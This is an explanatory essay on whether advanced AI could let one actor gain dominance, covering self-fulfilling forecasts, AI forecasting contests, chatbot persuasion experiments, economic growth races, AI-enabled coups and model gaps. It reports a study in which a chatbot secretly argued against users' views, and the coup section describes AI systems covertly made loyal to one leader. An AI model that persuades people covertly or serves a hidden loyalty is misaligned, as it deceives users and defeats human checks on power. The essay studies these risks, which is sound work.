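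*p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.5625.

A forecast of 56.25 percent makes people just careful enough for it to be correct.

A consistent forecast, one that matches the true probability after people react to it, always exists if the true probability changes without jumps as the published one changes. The true probability can't be lower than the published one when the published one is 0, and it can't be higher when the published one is 1. Because there are no jumps, the two must be equal at some published probability from 0 to 1.

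Sudden jumps in how people react can prevent this. Suppose everyone takes precautions if the published risk of an outbreak is above 50 percent, which cuts the actual risk to 20 percent, and otherwise nobody does, which leaves it at 80 percent. Then no single forecast is right. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can solve this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. If it published 50 percent about half the time and 51 percent the other half, outbreaks would happen about half the time, which matches its average forecast. This is a rather weak kind of accuracy, since outbreaks would follow about 80 percent of the 50 percent forecasts and 20 percent of the 51 percent forecasts.

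The 1954 proofs showed that consistent forecasts exist but not how to find them. Finding them is one of the problems in performative prediction, a field that began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). The simplest method is to publish a forecast, see how often the event happens, publish that figure instead, and repeat. In the outbreak example, a forecaster who started at 90 percent would go to 36, 68, 49, 61 and 54, with each error 40 percent smaller than the last. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point "performatively stable", because the forecaster's model is then the best one for the data that its use produces.

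They also worked out when this kind of retraining converges. It may not converge if people react too strongly. If a forecast of *p* made the true probability 1 − *p*, a forecaster who started at 90 percent would move to 10 percent, then back to 90, and would alternate forever. A forecaster who moved only halfway towards each new figure would reach the consistent forecast, 50 percent, in one step. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods converges to stability: those whose average performance catches up with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

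These results refute the claim that people are unpredictable in principle just because they react to forecasts. But a forecaster that doesn't already know how people react has to learn it from many similar cases, and the reactions must not change much in the meantime. Flu seasons or traffic jams might provide enough cases, but revolutions won't.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

Some forecasts come true because people act on them. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If depositors expect a run on the bank, each has good reason to withdraw before the others, and their withdrawals cause the run.

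Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of a bank run makes the run happen with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Three forecasts are then accurate once published: 0, 50 and 100 percent. A forecaster who started at 40 percent and kept publishing the observed frequency would go to 35, 28, 20 and 10 percent, and end up near 0. One who started at 60 percent would go to 65, 72, 80 and 90 percent, and end up near 100. Both would end up with excellent records, but the first forecaster's bank would be healthy and the second's ruined. A forecaster who understood this could steer the outcome by choosing which accurate forecast to publish.

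Accuracy doesn't determine which forecast to choose, so a system trained only to be accurate would have no reason to prefer the healthy bank. The 50 percent forecast is also calibrated, meaning that runs happen as often as the forecaster predicts, but it doesn't help predict when one will happen. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every calibration test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, even when other forecasts would have made those outcomes much easier to predict.

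*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering, and uses "performative power" to mean how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. In the outbreak example, the forecaster could push the risk down to 30 percent by announcing that an outbreak was certain. But that would be false, and people might stop believing its predictions. An honest forecaster could publish only 56.25 percent. Steering by honest prediction works only where expectations fulfil themselves.

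Revolts may be like this, since people are more likely to join one if they expect others to. A regime with a reputation for accurate forecasts might prevent a revolt by announcing that the revolt would fail, though its subjects would have good reason to distrust that particular forecast.

Other people can also change how expectations affect the outcome. If a government insures deposits, people who expect a run have much less reason to withdraw their money. If the probability of a run were 0.01 + 0.1*p*, where *p* is the published forecast, the only consistent forecast would be about 1.1 percent, so the forecaster could no longer choose among several. An equally trusted rival that published a different forecast might also weaken the forecaster's influence.

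A forecaster could keep its predictions secret, but people would still react to what it did, and opponents would try to be hard to predict. Morgenstern's example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and having to guess where Moriarty expects him to get off. Holmes can escape the endless guessing by tossing a fair coin to choose between two stations. No intelligence can then predict his choice with better than 50 percent accuracy, unless it can predict the coin. But Moriarty doesn't need to predict the choice if he has enough men to watch both stations.

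### How well AI forecasts human affairs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of them using simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that much of the error in such tasks cannot be eliminated, because the world is partly random, and that trained people already perform close to the limit.

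AI forecasting has improved very quickly since then. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup.

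The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a part. A more controlled comparison comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. Negative scores mean that the bots did worse:

| Round | Bots' average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
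| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals gave that outcome 50 percent, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41 percent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 49.9 percent. The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. When forecasters were ranked individually, professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

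The spring questions covered elections, geopolitics, business, sport, science and much else. One was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half.

ForecastBench, another test, takes its "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and conflict records, and its "market" questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But the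 institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those people worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also cites the professionals' large lead in the Metaculus rounds, but that lead had nearly disappeared by 2026.

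It also objects that some AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the prices they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. But the superforecasters' median hadn't either, so this result is better evidence that markets are hard to beat than that people forecast better than AI.

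Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction still holds, but narrowly, if "meaningfully outperform" means beating a team of trained people by a clear margin. A stronger version, in which people keep a lead, would be hard to defend. The next few rounds should test Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning better than the results so far. If people were already near the limit of accuracy, the bots' scores should level off around zero. If the scores keep rising, much of the error that seemed irreducible came from the limits of human forecasters.

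Even then, a contest could only rank forecasters against one another. The scores wouldn't show how predictable the world is. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise.

### Further ahead, and "what if"

The Metaculus questions resolve within months, and ForecastBench ranks systems 50 days after they enter. These forecasting agents are also too new for anyone to have checked their five- or ten-year predictions.

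Human forecasters have a poor record at that range. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that experts' accuracy in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance about five years out. Some slow-moving matters may be easier. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Who holds power under a stable regime might also change slowly enough to forecast, but nobody can infer that from a contest about next month's events.

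To steer, a forecaster must also know what would happen if it acted. Alexander distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. About a year before his post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there told him that they expect gradual improvement, and that AI probably still trails the best superforecasters on these questions.

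Even an accurate conditional forecast may be a bad guide to action. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition wins 80 percent of the time if it is bad and 20 percent if it is good. Whoever wins, a recession follows 60 percent of the time after a bad economy and 10 percent after a good one. The chance of a recession if the opposition wins is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50 percent,

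but if the government wins it is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20 percent.

Both forecasts are correct, but the election does not affect the economy, so rigging the election would not prevent a recession.

An AI could separate cause from coincidence by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many to ask people to forecast, but a machine could do it with fairly little computation. The AI would still have to include the factors that matter. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody can reload a real election, so rulers would have to learn from small trials or from events that only partly resemble the one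 they care about.

### How far can a chatbot move people?

A single conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions a good deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted ratings 2.9 points more on a 100-point scale than a written message from the same model, a 41 percent larger effect. This implies a shift of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

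Opinions about candidates in a prominent election may be harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters about 10 points.

In all these experiments, the researchers asked people to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that request in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into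 a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote for a monthly payment of $1,500, the researchers estimated that the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

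One reason was that the chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but the experiment found no sign that they were more persuaded. The passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

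Users were also slightly more likely than the comparison group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

The experiment could overstate or understate how well a chatbot can persuade people. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Both choices should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources.

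None of these experiments settles Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because changing your mind about basic income isn't acting against your own interests, and none of them compared the chatbots with trained persuaders. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) did compare GPT-4 with people. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the cases where one side did better. But the people it was compared with were ordinary online participants, and nobody in the debates was asked to give anything up.

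### From one conversation to a whole society

Forecasts for the next few months may be more useful for steering than they seem, because a regime that keeps correcting its course needs to forecast only as far as its next correction. Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI that was no more accurate than they are but much cheaper could make daily forecasts for every town, company and ministry, which would be a large practical advantage.

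However, the tournaments test forecasts of events that the forecasters hardly affect. A regime would need to predict reactions to its own actions, including the reactions of people trying to mislead it. Success in the tournaments is weak evidence of that ability.

How far persuasion can steer people depends largely on whether its effects add up. Suppose a chatbot moves someone 10 points every month, and 40 percent of the total shift survives until the next conversation. The shift just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would never exceed 16.7. If the 4 points that survive from each conversation were permanent, the shift just after the twelfth conversation would be 54 points. A one-month follow-up can't distinguish between these cases. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear sign of a growing effect, but their users received only a few short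 arguments.

Small effects can still decide close elections. If 40 percent of voters used the same chatbot and it switched 1 percent of those users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 0.8 points. Controlling what a society believes would take a much larger effect. Rival parties could also use their own chatbots, and users could switch to another company's.

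Those checks would be much weaker if one government or company controlled every chatbot that people could use. It could argue openly, as often as it liked, without losing users to a competitor. We therefore can't infer much about what an already dominant regime could do from the small effect of secret persuasion today, though that small effect does suggest that secret persuasion would be a difficult way to become dominant.

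A widely trusted AI might also influence people without changing what they want. If most depositors asked the same assistant whether their bank was safe, its answer could decide whether there was a run. If most citizens asked it whether a protest would be large enough to be worth joining, its answer might decide how many people came. This could happen even if every answer was honest and everyone acted sensibly on it. The persuasion experiments don't measure this, because they test whether a chatbot can change what someone thinks about an issue, not what they expect everyone else to do.

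## Could one actor get far enough ahead?

Secret persuasion alone is unlikely to make anyone dominant, so an actor seeking dominance would need another way to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody has such an advantage today, and the strongest AI models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best commercial ones. Whether one actor could dominate therefore depends on whether a lead of months could become overwhelming before rivals caught up or intervened.

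### Why a small lead might grow

If two powers grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. For example, if each grows by 3 percent a year and one starts out 10 percent larger, after a century both will be about 19 times their original size, and the leader will still be 10 percent larger.

The ratio does change if a larger power also grows at a higher percentage rate. Suppose each power grows as the square of its size:

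d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which gives *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*).

If the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0, their sizes are:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The leader ends up about 11 times the follower's size after growing a hundredfold, but most of that gap opens very late. After growing tenfold, the leader is only twice the follower's size. If something stops the acceleration early, a small lead stays small. Something must stop it eventually, since the equation makes the leader infinitely large at about time 0.91.

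The follower reaches every size about 0.09 units of time after the leader does, so its lag in time never changes. A rival can therefore stay exactly four months behind while falling further behind in what it can do.

The example assumes that the two powers don't trade, copy or steal from each other, or go to war. It also assumes that no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, holds either of them back.

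### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson relaxes some of these assumptions in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He thinks AGI could make growth faster than exponential, because an economy could use its output to build more workers, as computers and robots, which would produce more output. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military intervention.

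Countries that trade with one another grow roughly as one economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output, so if it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the other 75 percent would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to start with. The United States and its allies already have that together. The United States might also get there alone. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (Its share can't rise eightfold from 25 percent, but if the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be 73 percent.)

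A bloc with a bare majority of world output would still be far from dominance. By the equation above, a bloc that started with 51 percent would have to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99 percent, and one that started with 70 percent would have to grow about 74-fold. Growth would have to keep accelerating throughout, and the bloc would have to stop its rivals from catching up.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson imagines that output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. He doesn't think this would stop a determined leader, which would still have more than half of the remaining output. An economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in under two years.

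Davidson takes copying much more seriously. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. He thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A company that sells access to its AI also lets rivals train their own models on its output. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to help German factories build robots, which would then be in Germany.

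Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. Several governments would then share the lead and might not agree on how to use it.

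A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join a team of AI researchers in a data centre. The commenter argues that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

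This argument works well for research secrets but less well for products, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The outcome also depends on which kind of progress slows first. If AI software began improving more slowly while factories still took years to build, other countries could catch up in AI before the leader's industry had outgrown theirs.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of these resources, leaving its share unchanged. But a country that temporarily reached 90 percent could claim 90 percent of the solar system and keep it, even after others had copied all its technology. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could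 take nearly everything.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he finds unlikely but "strikingly plausible". It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more physical capital (factories, machines and so on) than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI might by then have improved far beyond AGI. The government would have strong security reasons to step in long before the company owned half the world's industry.

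### Taking over a state from within

An actor might not need to outgrow anyone if it could take over a powerful state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to do this. They think the most likely culprits are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They also think established democracies are at risk.

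Their central argument is that a leader would no longer need anyone's consent if AI systems that obeyed that leader replaced the soldiers and civil servants on whom even dictators now depend. The danger would be greater if someone had secretly made widely used systems loyal to themselves, or if only a few people had access to the most capable systems.

Suppose an illegal order works only if all 500 people who must carry it out obey, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of obeying. The order then works less than 1 percent of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace 450 of those people, it works about 60 percent of the time. Real soldiers and officials watch what others do, so their choices aren't independent, but the example shows how a small chance of refusal at each of many posts can protect a state. Keeping people in some of those posts would preserve part of that protection.

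A coup requires a lead over the other people in one's own country, not over foreign rivals. Two superpowers with equally good AI could each suffer a coup, and competition between them wouldn't protect either population. But the new ruler of one country would still have to overcome all the others to dominate the world. The coup would help mainly by removing the obstacle Davidson takes most seriously, the sales that spread technology abroad. A ruler whose AI systems ran the government and the economy could stop those sales even if everyone else in the country wanted them.

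### Why competition might continue

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important work only gradually. If a new system took ten years to transform factories and armies, rivals would have ten years to copy it. But this protects the balance of power only if everyone adopts AI slowly. A government that automated its army while others hesitated would gain an advantage over them.

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that advanced AI has to be a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes it as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system improving itself or making plans for the world. Many companies could supply these services, and customers could combine them as they liked.

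Drexler's model is a good answer to the idea that AI progress must produce one dominant mind, but a weaker answer to the fear of a dominant company or government, which could own most of the services. Today's commercial agents are also more general than his model suggests, although a company can run thousands of copies on separate, limited jobs.

Rivals might also act while they still could. Davidson leaves military action out of his analysis, which is probably its most important omission. A country that expected its share of world output to fall from 40 percent to 1 percent would still have the 40 percent, and perhaps nuclear weapons, when it decided how to respond. It could sabotage the leader's data centres, join an embargo or threaten war.

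But the warning might come late. In the growth example, the leader does not reach twice the follower's size until time 0.82, but by 0.9 it is 11 times larger. Governments that waited until the leader was clearly pulling away would have about a tenth as long to respond as they had already waited.

Members of a winning bloc, like Bostrom's conspirators, would have reason to fear one another, since some might later outgrow the rest. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

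### How far apart are developers now?

The best public evidence comes from comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several researchers have measured how long open models take to match closed models' scores.

In December, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, published one such comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap from the research group Epoch AI and its own estimate based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's measurement of the gap in hacking and other cyber skills.

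| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon's open model, Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average gap (Mozilla) | about 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | 6–7 months |

These gaps are small by the standards of most industries, which makes power more likely to be spread among several actors. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with every round of releases.

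Tests can make followers look closer than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark suits a particular period. Once the leader scores nearly full marks on a test, for example, it can't extend its lead on that test by much, even if it keeps improving.

There is less evidence about the gaps among the leading companies. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Such rankings cover only announced models, so a company that had kept a much stronger model to itself would have a larger lead than they show.

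### When AI does the research

If AI speeds up the development of better AI, the gap between the leader and its rivals may start to widen, as in the growth example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

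The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. An AI that does some research jobs well and others badly will speed up the whole process less than its best results suggest, because people still have to do the jobs it does badly.

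METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

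Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rival and starts working at 1.9 times its old pace. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the developer will have made as much progress as it used to make in 7.6 months. Once the rival speeds up too, it will still be four months behind, but the difference between their models will be nearly twice as large as before. This favours concentration, unless the rival can speed up sooner.

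A well-funded rival may be able to keep up, because companies sell many of the same agents to the public. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, which such a rival could afford. The leaders would gain a more lasting advantage from models and methods they kept to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Leading companies are therefore already trying to slow the spread of knowledge, though ordinary commercial competition is enough to explain why.

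Falling prices help followers more clearly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026, for Epoch AI) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, by 66 percent every three months. At that rate, someone who waited four months would pay about a quarter of the original price. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down.

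Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between leader and follower. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of capability, so open models threaten those companies less than they seem to. If everyone can run 13 times as many copies for the same money, neither of two rivals with equal funding and the same models gains on the other. Low prices would spread power most if older AI could defend against the newest, which might be possible if defence were easier than attack.

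### Two companies, one kind of discovery

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This suggests that leading developers may make important discoveries at about the same time, which would make it hard for any one of them to get far ahead.

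The evidence is limited. The companies say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months", and they are withholding the exact dates. They also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. Even a gap of a few weeks might have mattered if the first company had wanted to use its discovery as a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to safer cryptography in the first half of 2027, so an attacker who kept such a discovery secret could have had months before its targets were safe.

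The case also shows how knowledge can spread among companies while staying concentrated in one country. Both companies are American and told the American government before the public. A government that learned of every such discovery first could gain a lead over other states even if no company had a lead over its competitors. But Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American laboratories are not the only ones, so other countries may make similar discoveries.

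### What to measure

A gap in months means little unless we also know how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *T* months, a leader *L* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long. Mozilla's figures, a gap of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, give a ratio of 1.74. If the doubling time fell to one month and the gap stayed the same, the ratio would be about 21. If the gap shrank in proportion, to 0.8 months, the ratio would still be 1.74.

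The most useful measurement would therefore track the lag and the doubling time as AI takes over more of the research, using each developer's best internal models. If progress sped up but the lag stayed constant, that would be evidence for concentration, whereas a lag that shrank at least as fast as the doubling time would be evidence for continued competition. Companies could give an outside evaluator the necessary data in confidence, but the evaluator would have to be free to publish the result.

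Having models that can handle longer tasks doesn't necessarily give an actor power over its rivals. Researchers could test for that power more directly in cyber exercises by giving attackers the newest models and defenders older ones, then measuring how old the defenders' models can be before the attackers usually win. If defenders could hold out with models six months old, the gaps in the table would be far from decisive in cyberspace, though a lead might still matter more in robotics or weapons design.

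## What would be left of human choice

Even if one actor got far enough ahead and the order it set up lasted, the argument's fifth link, that people would lose their choices, wouldn't follow. If citizens would vote to keep their democracy at every election for a thousand years, their country's future is settled, but they are still free. People can also lack freedom when the future is open, as almost everyone does in a country where warlords overthrow one another every few years.

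Take a young woman, Ana, who is deciding whether to become a nurse or a teacher. People might say she has no real choice for any of four reasons:

- An AI already knows that she will choose nursing.
- The government has closed the teacher-training colleges.
- Whoever designed her made her want to be a nurse.
- She can choose either job, but nothing that she or anyone else chooses will affect who governs or where civilisation is heading.

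An AI could bring about any of these without the others, and they are not equally bad.

### When someone knows what you will choose

Christian philosophers worried for centuries about how people could choose freely if God already knew what they would choose. If an infallible forecaster knew yesterday that Ana would choose nursing, she will choose it. She can't change what the forecaster knew, so it seems she can't choose anything else.

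The simplest argument that a forecast rules out choice makes a mistake in logic. Nobody can know something false, so it is necessarily true that if someone knows Ana will choose nursing, she will, but it doesn't follow that she has to choose it. Augustine made a related point in the 390s, when he wrote that foreseeing an event doesn't force it to happen, just as remembering an event doesn't force it to have happened.

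The philosopher Nelson Pike gave a stronger version of the argument in 1965. In it, God believed long before Ana was born that she would choose nursing, and God cannot be wrong. To choose teaching, she would need the power to make God's past belief different. Philosophers still dispute this, but the argument requires a forecaster that could not be mistaken, and a superintelligence could be. If it gave nursing a probability of 99.9 percent and Ana chose teaching, it would just have made a bad forecast.

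Whatever makes a person predictable is a more serious threat to her freedom than the forecast itself. Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as it comes from the person's own reasons and nobody forces it. You can predict that an honest friend will refuse a bribe without thinking any less of the refusal. Incompatibilists disagree. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth. Since neither is up to us, he concluded, our actions wouldn't be either.

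But if van Inwagen is right and the world is deterministic, Ana was unfree before anyone built an AI. Incompatibilists who believe in free will can also count some predictable acts as free. Robert Kane, for example, holds that people can act freely out of a settled character if undetermined choices earlier in life helped to form it. Neither view implies that forecasting alone, however accurate, would take away a choice that people had before.

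A forecaster that is ready to intervene is different from one that only predicts. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment, Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will step in if it is the wrong thing. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Some incompatibilists reply that if the decision is truly undetermined, Black can have no reliable sign of it in advance. Whichever side is right, Jones has good reason to worry about Black's power over him.

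### Living under a kind overseer

Bostrom's nearly undetectable guardian is a machine singleton that enforces only a few background conditions, such as security. It resembles Black in Frankfurt's thought experiment, who intervenes only if a person is about to choose something other than what Black wants. Whether people would be free under such a guardian depends on what freedom requires.

Joseph Raz might have thought people could be quite free even if a superintelligence steered the future. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to use them, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later, and a woman on a desert island who spends every moment escaping a fierce animal. Neither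 has an adequate range of options, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all about staying alive. The options must also differ from one another, since a hundred identical houses offer less choice than a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

A guardian that only stopped people from building doomsday weapons would remove an option that hardly anyone wants. People could still choose their careers, religions and friends. Bostrom adds that the guardian might increase diversity among the world's inhabitants, which could give them more options than anyone has today. But it would do this only if diversity helped it achieve its goals.

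That condition would trouble Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of the republican theory of freedom. For Pettit, you are unfree if someone dominates you, meaning that they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow your interests as you see them. A master therefore dominates a slave even if he is kind and never interferes. Democratic laws interfere all the time but needn't dominate, because citizens can contest them.

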